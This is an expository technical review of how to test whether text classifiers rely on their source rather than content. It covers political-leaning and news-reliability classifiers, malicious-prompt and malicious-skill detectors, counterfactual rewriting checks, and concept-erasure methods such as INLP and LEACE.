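*We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest test of debiased text classifiers on new sources, in which the task was to label news articles as left, centre or right. The dataset contains 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, collected through AllSides, a website that rates the leaning of individual articles. The ratings matched the outlet's leaning for all but 1,080 articles (3.1%), so a classifier could label almost every article correctly just by recognising its outlet.

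With the names of authors and outlets deleted from the text, BERT still correctly predicted the outlet of 80.1% of articles, compared with 10.2% for always guessing the most common outlet.

The test set had 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. In one condition, the model trained on other articles from those 12 outlets and on articles from the other 61 outlets. In the second condition, 46 of those 61 outlets were used for training and 15 for validation, and no articles from the 12 test outlets were used for either. Both conditions used the same test articles, so a difference in results can't be due to one test being harder.

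Baly and colleagues tried two debiasing methods in the second condition. One was an adversary that predicted the outlet. The other, triplet pre-training, shows the encoder three articles on the same topic at a time: an anchor $a$, an article $p$ with the same leaning from a different outlet, and an article $n$ with a different leaning from the anchor's own outlet. With $D$ as the distance between two representations, the encoder minimises

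$$\max\left(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \epsilon,\; 0\right)$$

which pulls articles together by leaning and pushes them apart within an outlet.

| BERT model | Accuracy | F1, averaged over labels | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest label | 41.67% | 19.61 | 0.92 |
| Outlets seen in training, no debiasing | 79.83% | 80.19 | 0.33 |
| Outlets not seen, no debiasing | 36.75% | 35.53 | 0.90 |
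| Outlets not seen, adversary | 46.22% | 43.87 | 0.59 |
| Outlets not seen, triplet pre-training | 51.41% | 48.26 | 0.51 |

Without debiasing, accuracy fell by 43 points on unseen outlets, to below what always guessing the most common label would score. That baseline requires knowing which label is most common in the test set. The 79.83% is close to what outlet recognition alone could achieve. A classifier that named the right outlet 80% of the time and predicted that outlet's usual leaning would be right on about 78% of articles, plus some where it named the wrong outlet but got the leaning right by chance.

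To see how much of the loss a debiasing method recovers, divide its gain on unseen outlets by the whole gap:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{debiased, unseen} - \text{plain, unseen}}{\text{plain, seen} - \text{plain, unseen}}$$

For the adversary, this share is 9.47 / 43.08, or about 22%, and for triplet pre-training it is 14.66 / 43.08, or about 34%. With a smaller recurrent network in place of BERT, the shares were 24% and 42%. Even a classifier that used only content might not reach 100%, because the 79.83% score on familiar outlets includes whatever the model gained by recognising them.

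The mean error, in the last column of the table, is more favourable to debiasing. It counts one for confusing neighbouring labels and two for confusing left with right, so subtracting the share of wrong answers leaves the share of left-right confusions. That share was about 27% of articles without debiasing, 5% with the adversary and 2% with triplet pre-training. The debiased models may have learned something about ideology that carries over to new outlets, or they may have answered "centre" more often when unsure, which would also reduce left-right confusions.

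Another experiment suggests that triplet pre-training did make BERT's article representations more useful. Baly and colleagues built a classifier that used only the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers, with no article text, and it reached 62.69% on the unseen outlets. Adding the plain BERT representation of the article raised this to 63.12%, while adding the triplet-trained one raised it to 72.00%. Because the profiles describe the outlet, the combined model uses information about the source by design. That may be fine if those profiles are available for every new outlet, but it doesn't solve the original problem.

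There are several reasons to treat these numbers as rough:

- Baly and colleagues trained each model only once, with fixed seeds, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.
- The model that had seen the test outlets also had about 17% more training articles (26,828 compared with 22,969), which may account for a small part of the gap.
- They tested the debiased models only on unseen outlets, so the results don't show what debiasing would cost on familiar ones.
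- The adversary's gain amounts to about 114 articles, and each test outlet contributed 100. A large improvement on two outlets could have produced all of it, and they didn't report results by outlet.

Triplet pre-training also depends on outlets that publish articles with different leanings. Each triplet includes two articles from the same outlet with different leanings, so at least one must differ from the outlet's usual leaning. The corpus has 1,080 such exceptions and the method used 35,017 triplets, so each exception must have appeared in more than 30 triplets on average. If every source in a corpus had a single label, the method couldn't form any triplets.

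### How far recognising websites can take a classifier

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, studied a collection of news articles from 2018, each labelled with its website's reliability. They compared a random split with a split by website, repeated the website split five times, and kept the two labels equally common. As a control on the random split, they shuffled the labels among the websites, so that a classifier could do well only by recognising each site and remembering its arbitrary label.

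| Model and input | Random split | Unseen websites | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

RoBERTa learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones, so a model could score 97% on a random split without having learned anything about reliability. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models were only memorising websites. That is probably too strong, because RoBERTa still correctly classified 80% of articles from new websites, where guessing would get half right. It had learned something that carries over to new websites, although this may be a style that unreliable sites share.

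The shuffled-label control takes little compute and works even when every source has only one label. It shows how high a classifier can score by recognising sources, but not how much a classifier trained on the real labels relies on them.

Results on new websites varied enormously. For RoBERTa with titles and articles, the standard deviation across the five splits was 11.9 points. The worst split gave less than 60% and the best more than 90%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some test sites closely resembled training sites. For each test site $s$, they computed

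$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the nearest training site with the other label}}{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the nearest training site with the same label}}$$

With four measures of distance, the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best had scores about 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as the ten it classified worst. This supports their suspicion, but the comparison is partly circular because they measured the distances in RoBERTa's own representation, which training had shaped to separate the labels. A site that RoBERTa classifies correctly will tend to lie near other sites with the same label for this reason alone.

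The age of the articles doesn't seem to explain the drop. The models' accuracy on articles from each month of 2019 did not clearly decline as the time gap from the training data grew. *Yesterday's News* similarly found that its baseline model had particular trouble with new classes of publisher, while year-to-year changes within the same publishers mattered less than expected. That model also did worse on publishers with few articles.

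### Seven remedies for malicious-prompt classifiers

The AUROC of Fomin's malicious-prompt classifiers fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on left-out datasets, and the datasets were easy to identify from the same inputs. Fomin repeated the comparison with activations from three other language models, and the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165 across all four. For the three additional models, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the left-out datasets, so their true gaps may be slightly larger.

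Single-label datasets don't explain the whole effect. Among the five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels, accuracy was 12.5 points higher in cross-validation than when the dataset was left out of training. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one of these datasets, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, points |
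|---|---|
| Adversary that predicts the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting texts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of malicious text | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two labels | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Removing 22 dataset-dependent sparse features | +0.7 |

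None of the seven remedies came close to closing the gap. The table gives accuracy and the main gap is in AUROC, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the accuracy gaps on individual datasets were as large as 25 points. The last remedy used a different language model from the other six.

The averages also hide large gains and losses on individual datasets. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry information about whether a text is malicious. The adversary raised accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowered it by 9 on another. Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results across seeds, though the search wasn't exhaustive.

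Baly and colleagues gained more than nine points on new sources with adversarial training, so the method doesn't always fail there. Their training could change all of BERT's weights, while Fomin's remedies were applied to activations from a fixed language model. This may explain some of the difference in results, but the tasks and datasets differ too much to be sure.

### When a drop has another cause

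A new source usually differs from the training sources in more than house style. It may cover other topics, come from another period, or follow different labelling rules. Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa's correct predictions were associated with words about sport and its errors with words about politics. A classifier with this pattern would do worse on a new site that covered mostly politics, even if it had never learned to recognise a publisher.

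Two comparisons help to separate these causes. One, which Baly and colleagues used, is to test the same documents with and without the rest of their source in the training data. The other is to train and test a classifier within the left-out source. If that classifier reaches only 82%, then 80% from a model that has never seen the source is a good result.

Leaving out a source can also change the mix of labels. Wang and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on Skills, about 80% of which were malicious, and tested it on three held-out collections. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 0.932 on a random split and 0.665 on the held-out collections. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious Skills, but its false positive rate rose from 9.4% to 62.4%, apparently because it had learned to label anything unfamiliar as malicious.

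When Wang and colleagues discarded malicious Skills until the two labels were equally common, the false positive rate on the held-out collections fell to 43.3%. The harmless test Skills were the same as before, so the improvement must have come from the change in training, which means the label mix caused part of the original failure. But the rate on the balanced random split was only 5.6%, so a large gap remained. The researchers don't attribute the remaining gap to the source alone, because the collections also differ in how people built and labelled them.

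They also tested whether near-copies were inflating the score on the random split, by grouping malicious Skills built on similar templates and keeping each group on one side of the split. Macro-F1 fell only from 0.932 to 0.916, so near-copies can't explain most of the drop to 0.665.

### Why a small drop can be misleading

If all the sources with the same label share a shortcut, leaving out one source doesn't remove the shortcut from training. Suppose every satirical site in a corpus ends its articles with the same kind of subscription notice. A classifier could learn the notice from ten sites and use it to classify every article from the eleventh correctly. It would then fail on a satirical site without the notice.

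*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example. RoBERTa distinguished propaganda from ordinary news with 99.7% accuracy, which made the researchers suspicious, so they also tested it on sources left out of training. They followed good practice, using separate sources to decide when to stop training and averaging five runs. But all the propaganda came from five outlets founded after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the paper mentions that AI may have written some of it. If all five outlets published AI-written articles, a classifier that only detected machine writing would still do well on whichever outlet was left out.

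Shared templates can have the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' split by source, 321 groups of malicious Skills with similar structures had members on both sides. One of the ready-made scanners they tested was related to a held-out collection, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.349 to 0.254 when they dropped that collection from the test. Calling a source unseen therefore requires checking how the developers built every part of the system, including any tools or models you didn't train yourself.

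A stricter test leaves out whole groups of related sources, such as all those with the same owner or collection method. Fomin did this with categories of malicious prompts. The classifier's combined accuracy on two datasets of directly harmful requests was 71.1% when each was left out separately, but 44.6% when both were left out together. Training on each dataset had evidently helped the classifier with the other. This might be because the datasets shared a format, or simply because they contained the same kind of request, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

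### Sources with only one label

If all the texts from a left-out source have the same label, testing on that source gives only a true positive rate or only a false positive rate, and neither means much alone. For example, a classifier that labels everything as satire would score 100% on every satirical site.

Wang and colleagues had 11 collections that supplied malicious Skills, but they could properly test only four of them one at a time. Of the other seven, six had no suitable harmless Skills and one had only three Skills altogether. The false positive rate ranged from 50% to 93% across the four, and they chose not to average the results.

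Even when a source has both labels, an uneven mix can distort a summary score. One of the four collections had 21 malicious and 455 harmless Skills. The classifier caught 95.2% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 63.3% of the harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.33. With the same two error rates and equal numbers of each label, macro-F1 would have been 0.63. Reporting the two rates for each source is therefore better than reporting a single F1 score.

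Pooling the predictions from all the folds, as Fomin did, makes it possible to compute one AUROC despite the single-label datasets. But each fold has its own classifier, so the pooled AUROC compares some malicious texts scored by one classifier with harmless texts scored by another, and those scores may not be on the same scale. A low AUROC might therefore reflect inconsistent scales rather than poor ranking within each fold.

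A better option is to leave out sources in pairs, one for each label. McHardy and colleagues' satire corpus has eleven satirical sites and four regular ones, which makes 44 possible pairs. Each pair gives both error rates and an AUROC from a single classifier. The pairs still have to be large enough, and removing a dominant source changes the remaining training data. For example, performance might drop on a pair that includes *Der Postillon* simply because the classifier was trained on much less satire.

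### How many sources are enough

The number of sources usually limits the precision of the result more than the number of documents does. Classification errors tend to be correlated within a source, so a thousand more articles from the same publisher reveal little about how the classifier will perform on a different publisher.

Fomin's results show how much this matters. If you treat the 105,000 texts as independent, the 95% margin of error around the overall accuracy of 81.8% is about 0.2 points. But accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If the 17 datasets are a sample of those the classifier might meet, the margin around their average is

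$$\pm\, t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}} = \pm\, 2.12 \times \frac{16.4}{\sqrt{17}} \approx \pm\, 8.4 \text{ points}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation, $K$ is the number of datasets, and $t$ is the usual multiplier for a sample of that size. Fomin's published interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, reflects only the number of texts. For Zhou and colleagues' five website splits, the same formula gives a margin of about 15 points around 80.4%. Both calculations are approximate, since the folds share most of their training data and the five splits draw on the same websites.

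Comparing the debiased and undebiased models source by source gives a more precise answer, because a difficult source lowers both models' scores. You can count the sources on which debiasing helped. If debiasing made no real difference, each source would be equally likely to move either way. With five sources, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16, so even a unanimous improvement narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold, though with six sources it would pass. With 12 sources, as in Baly and colleagues' test set, debiasing would have to help on at least ten to pass.

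## Changing the confounder and watching the prediction

A classifier relies on the source if changing the source's trace in a document would change the prediction, so the most direct test is to make that change. Breaking errors down by source, changing the source-label correlation and leaving sources out all compare different sets of documents, so a difference in topic or difficulty can look like reliance. An intervention avoids this by comparing each document with an altered copy. You can alter either the text or the encoder's representation of it.

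### Swapping an article's publisher

The simplest edits delete or replace explicit markers of the source, such as the publisher's name, the dateline and standard closing notices. Replacing markers is usually better than deleting them, because an article without a name or dateline may look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could change the prediction. A more thorough edit is to rewrite the whole article in another publisher's house style while keeping its content.

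The test records whether each article's predicted label flips and how far its predicted probability moves. In the invented corpus, classifier M flags 98% of A's satire but 40% of B's. If the articles are otherwise alike, a perfect swap from A to B would flip M's prediction for 58% of A's satire. The same swap would flip none of classifier C's predictions and all of classifier S's.

The flip rate depends on how many articles are borderline, so it helps to measure the shift in log-odds too. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, show what to expect from a classifier that fully exploits the training correlation. They assume that the source and the content are independent within each label. Swapping the source then shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every document:

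$$\text{logit} f(x_A) - \text{logit} f(x_B) = \log\frac{P(A \mid \text{satire})}{P(A \mid \text{news})} - \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{satire})}{P(B \mid \text{news})}$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are versions of one article in the styles of A and B. In the invented corpus, the shift is log 9 + log 9, or about 4.39. The table shows what it does to three articles:

| Probability of satire from content alone | A's version | B's version |
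|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 |

The publisher matters equally in all three rows, but only the first article clearly changes label. If a debiased classifier had an average shift of 0.44, that would still be a tenth of the shift that full use of the correlation would produce.

Any edit can change a prediction, so the test needs a control paraphrase that changes about as many words but keeps the publisher's style. Suppose you test a debiased classifier on 200 articles, 50 from each cell. Swapping the publisher flips 24 predictions, 21 of them towards the new publisher's usual label. Paraphrasing flips 12, six in each direction. The two edits differ more in the direction of their flips than in their flip rates of 12% and 6%. If the swap had no systematic effect, a split at least as uneven as 21–3 would occur about once in 3,600 tries. This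 classifier still relies on the publisher, though much less than M, for which a perfect swap would flip 116 of the 200 predictions.

The test also works when every source has only one label. For example, *The Onion* publishes no serious articles, but someone can rewrite a serious article from another source in its style.

Kumar and colleagues could make such an edit exactly in their artificial dataset, because the confounder affects only the padding that lengthens some sentences, and that padding has no meaning. They couldn't do this in their real datasets, because nobody knows exactly which words in a tweet would differ if its author were a different gender.

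### Checking edits that language models write

Language models can now rewrite thousands of documents cheaply, but an edit may change the true label, which is the most serious of several possible problems. For example, deleting "dpo" from an article in *Der Postillon* removes both a mark of the publisher and a joke about a news agency.

*UNMASK* checks that each edit removes the suspect pattern without changing the correct label. GPT-4o makes a minimal edit to remove the pattern, such as a negation word, and code confirms that it is gone. A model from another family then judges whether the original label still holds. If it doesn't, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. By this test, BERT exploited nine of ten patterns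 in MNLI and RoBERTa exploited six.

In a human audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label and six changed it. Label changes at that rate could lower the average probability by up to six percentage points even if the classifier ignored the pattern, so effects close to the three-point threshold are weak evidence that it relies on the pattern.

A rewriting model may also add its own style. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening so that it began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model disliked opening vowels.

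Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the review a second time so that it again began with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect of the starting vowel, because both are free of typos. To test for reliance on the publisher, you would rewrite publisher A's article in publisher B's style, rewrite the result back into A's style, and compare the two rewrites. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

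Reber and colleagues also tested a sentiment classifier whose predictions should not depend on a review's length. As they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the test data, the single-rewrite estimate fell below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. They also evaluated a reward model meant to correct an earlier model's biases, including its preference for long answers. Double rewriting showed a smaller improvement than a plain comparison of long and short answers did.

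Double rewriting removes the bias only if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Matton and colleagues warn that one direction may need only a small, natural substitution while the other needs a longer or clumsier rewrite. Turning agency prose into the style of a satirical site could easily need the longer or clumsier rewrite, and it might add jokes.

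An edit can also change too little, leaving subtle traces of the old source. *UNMASK* can't test for house style, because it only handles patterns that a line of code can detect. A separate source classifier can check the edited articles for remaining traces. If it still attributes most of them to A, an unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the debiased classifier ignores the source. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes similar checks for edits to representations, using separate probes to measure how fully an edit changes the target property (completeness) and how well it leaves other properties alone (selectivity).

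Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, compared language-model edits with reference counterfactuals. They wrote equations for how attributes such as gender, education and work experience affect one another, and GPT-4o turned each set of values into a text. To create a reference counterfactual, they changed one attribute, recalculated the others, and had GPT-4o generate a new text with the same template and author persona.

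They then measured how well other methods estimated the effect of each change on five models' predictions. Editing the original text with a language model gave an average error of 0.55, where zero is perfect, and ranked the effects of two changes correctly 49% of the time. Searching for the most similar existing text with the new attribute value gave an error of 0.34 and ranked the effects correctly 74% of the time.

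These results are discouraging, but the reference measures something slightly different from reliance. In the job-application data, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, because the equations link the two, whereas a test of reliance should hold education fixed. Language-model edits also did better than matching on an earlier benchmark with human-written counterfactuals. Still, the newer results are a good reason to read a sample of the edits before trusting the numbers.

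### Removing the source from the representation

Editing text requires some idea of how the source shows in the writing. Editing the representation requires only source labels. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this approach to test whether BERT needs grammatical properties to predict words. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representation.
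2. Remove the direction that the probe uses. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, each representation $h$ becomes $h - (w \cdot h)w$.
3. Repeat both steps until a new linear probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the commonest value.
4. Pass the altered representations to the original, unchanged head and see how its predictions change.

The first three steps are called iterative null-space projection (INLP), because the null space of a probe is the set of vectors that don't affect its output. Removing any directions can hurt a model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows some of their results. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

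| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row clearly shows information that a probe can find but the head doesn't need. The coarse part-of-speech result suggests that the head uses that property, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The grammatical-role result is much harder to interpret because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, leaving little of the representation.

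### Damage to classifiers that never used the source

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on clean classifiers, which didn't use the concept, so removing it should have left their accuracy unchanged. On MNLI, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On the two tweet datasets, it fell below 60% under the same condition. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all these classifiers used the concept.

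This happens because the probe also learns from the content. When most of A's articles are satire, signs of satire help the probe identify A. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe trained to maximise its margin can use content even when the source's own features identify it perfectly. It does so if the content also separates the sources among the articles closest to the probe's decision boundary.

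Suppose a representation has two coordinates, a content score $c$ (positive for satire) and a source score $s$ (+1 for A and −1 for B). A clean head predicts satire whenever $c$ is positive. The probe should use only $s$, but its weights are 0.6 on content and 0.8 on source. Removing its direction changes the content coordinate to

$$c' = c - 0.6\,(0.6c + 0.8s) = 0.64c - 0.48s$$

A mildly satirical article with a content score of 0.5 now gets −0.16 if it comes from A, and the head labels it news. If it comes from B, it gets 0.80 and the head labels it satire. The removal has therefore made a clean classifier depend on the source.

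This step leaves only one direction. If content scores are +1 for satire and −1 for news, that direction still identifies the source of every aligned article, so the next probe uses it and INLP removes it too. With no directions left, the head can do no better than chance.

Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. When 80% of sentences in the artificial dataset followed the correlation, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing the padding moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

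### Do better erasure and random controls help?

LEACE needs far fewer directions than INLP. When *LEACE* repeated the coarse part-of-speech test, its method reduced the rank of BERT's representation by 17, compared with 360 for INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the methods on three properties. With INLP, for two of the three, removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing the property did. For fine part of speech, word accuracy was 4.9% with random directions removed and 14.6% with the property removed. With LEACE, the figures were 94.0% and 71.0%, so removing the property did more harm than removing random directions, as expected if BERT uses the property.

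Closed-form erasure therefore avoids removing too many directions, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated labels. *LEACE* proves that linear erasure succeeds only if every source has the same average representation. A clean classifier's satire score should be higher on average for source A, which publishes more satire, so any linear method that makes the averages equal must change that score.

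In the two-coordinate example, let content scores be +1 for satire and −1 for news, with 90% of articles in the aligned cells. The average content score is then 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, and LEACE replaces $c$ with $c - 0.8s$. A new article with a content score of 0.5 gets −0.3 if it is from A and 1.3 if it is from B, so the clean head again gives different labels to equally satirical articles.

Removing random directions can't reveal this mistake. In the experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, removing 12 to 45 of them lowered BERT's word accuracy by less than half a point, because a few random directions rarely affect what the head uses. Erasing the source from the clean classifier would do more damage because it changes the content score.

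Elazar and colleagues proposed another control, giving the removed property back as an explicit input and retraining the later layers. If accuracy recovers, they take this as evidence that losing the property caused the damage. But in the example, a retrained head could add $0.8s$ to the altered score and recover $c$ exactly. The clean classifier would pass this control too and still look as if it had used the source.

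*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a projection meant to limit the loss of task information. It removes the concept's covariance with the representation while preserving the label's. With a retrained head, SPLICE lost less accuracy than LEACE as the correlation between concept and label grew. But it also makes the average representations equal across the concept's values, so it can't leave a clean head's scores unchanged on correlated data either.

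They also tested SPLICE on a frozen language model, to remove gender stereotypes about professions but keep factual information, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They measured how much a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". For Llama 2 7B, the factor was originally 15.7. LEACE lowered it to 12.1 and SPLICE raised it to 24.3, so both methods changed the model's use of factual gender.

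Simai and colleagues state that no method can completely erase a concept while completely preserving useful information that is statistically entangled with it. The best remedy is to remove the correlation before fitting the eraser, by balancing the sources within each label. In the two-coordinate example, the average content score is then zero for both sources, so LEACE removes $s$ and leaves $c$ unchanged. This fits the MNLI result of Kumar and colleagues, where the clean classifier avoided the collapse only when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated.

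Running the same eraser on a clean classifier gives a baseline. If erasing the source changes 9% of the debiased classifier's predictions and 8% of the clean one's, there is little evidence that the debiased classifier uses the source. When every source has a single label, balancing is impossible, so editing the text is a better choice.

The size of the effect also depends on the erasure method. *LEACE* also erased part of speech from every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older closed-form method, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The comparison with random directions suggests that the model uses part of speech to some extent, but a test with only the older method would have overstated how much.

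### When other traces do the same work

A prediction that doesn't change is harder to interpret than one that does. Suppose A's articles contain the publisher's name, a distinctive dateline and a closing notice, and the classifier needs only one of them to recognise A. Deleting any one of them alone would not change the prediction, even if the classifier used nothing but the publisher. Deleting all three together would reveal this reliance, and so would adding one of them to an article from B.

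*UNMASK* normally removes all the verified patterns in a text at once, so the measured effect may be larger than any one pattern's contribution. On the toxic-comment data, all ten patterns passed this joint test. When the edits removed only one pattern at a time, one of the ten no longer passed for BERT. Perhaps BERT never used that pattern, or perhaps the remaining patterns compensated for its removal. Running both versions of the test identifies patterns that need further checking, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

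An unchanged prediction can be misleading, as the sentiment results show. *UNMASK* tested 13 word patterns from two sets of film reviews and found that BERT exploited none of them. It treats this as expected, because sentiment words express the label itself. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a rewriter that deleted "awful" would probably have had to replace it with another negative word. BERT could therefore depend heavily on such words and still give the same prediction.

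Representations can also contain redundant traces of the confounder. After 20 rounds of INLP, a linear probe could still predict part of speech from BERT better than by guessing the most common class. Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces, as Saillenfest and Lemberger point out, and a head with a hidden layer might still use them. Redundancy could also help explain why removing 22 dataset-dependent features made so little difference to Fomin's malicious-prompt classifier. Before treating an unchanged prediction as evidence against reliance, it is worth training a new nonlinear probe on the edited representations, with sources balanced within each label, to see whether it can still identify the source.
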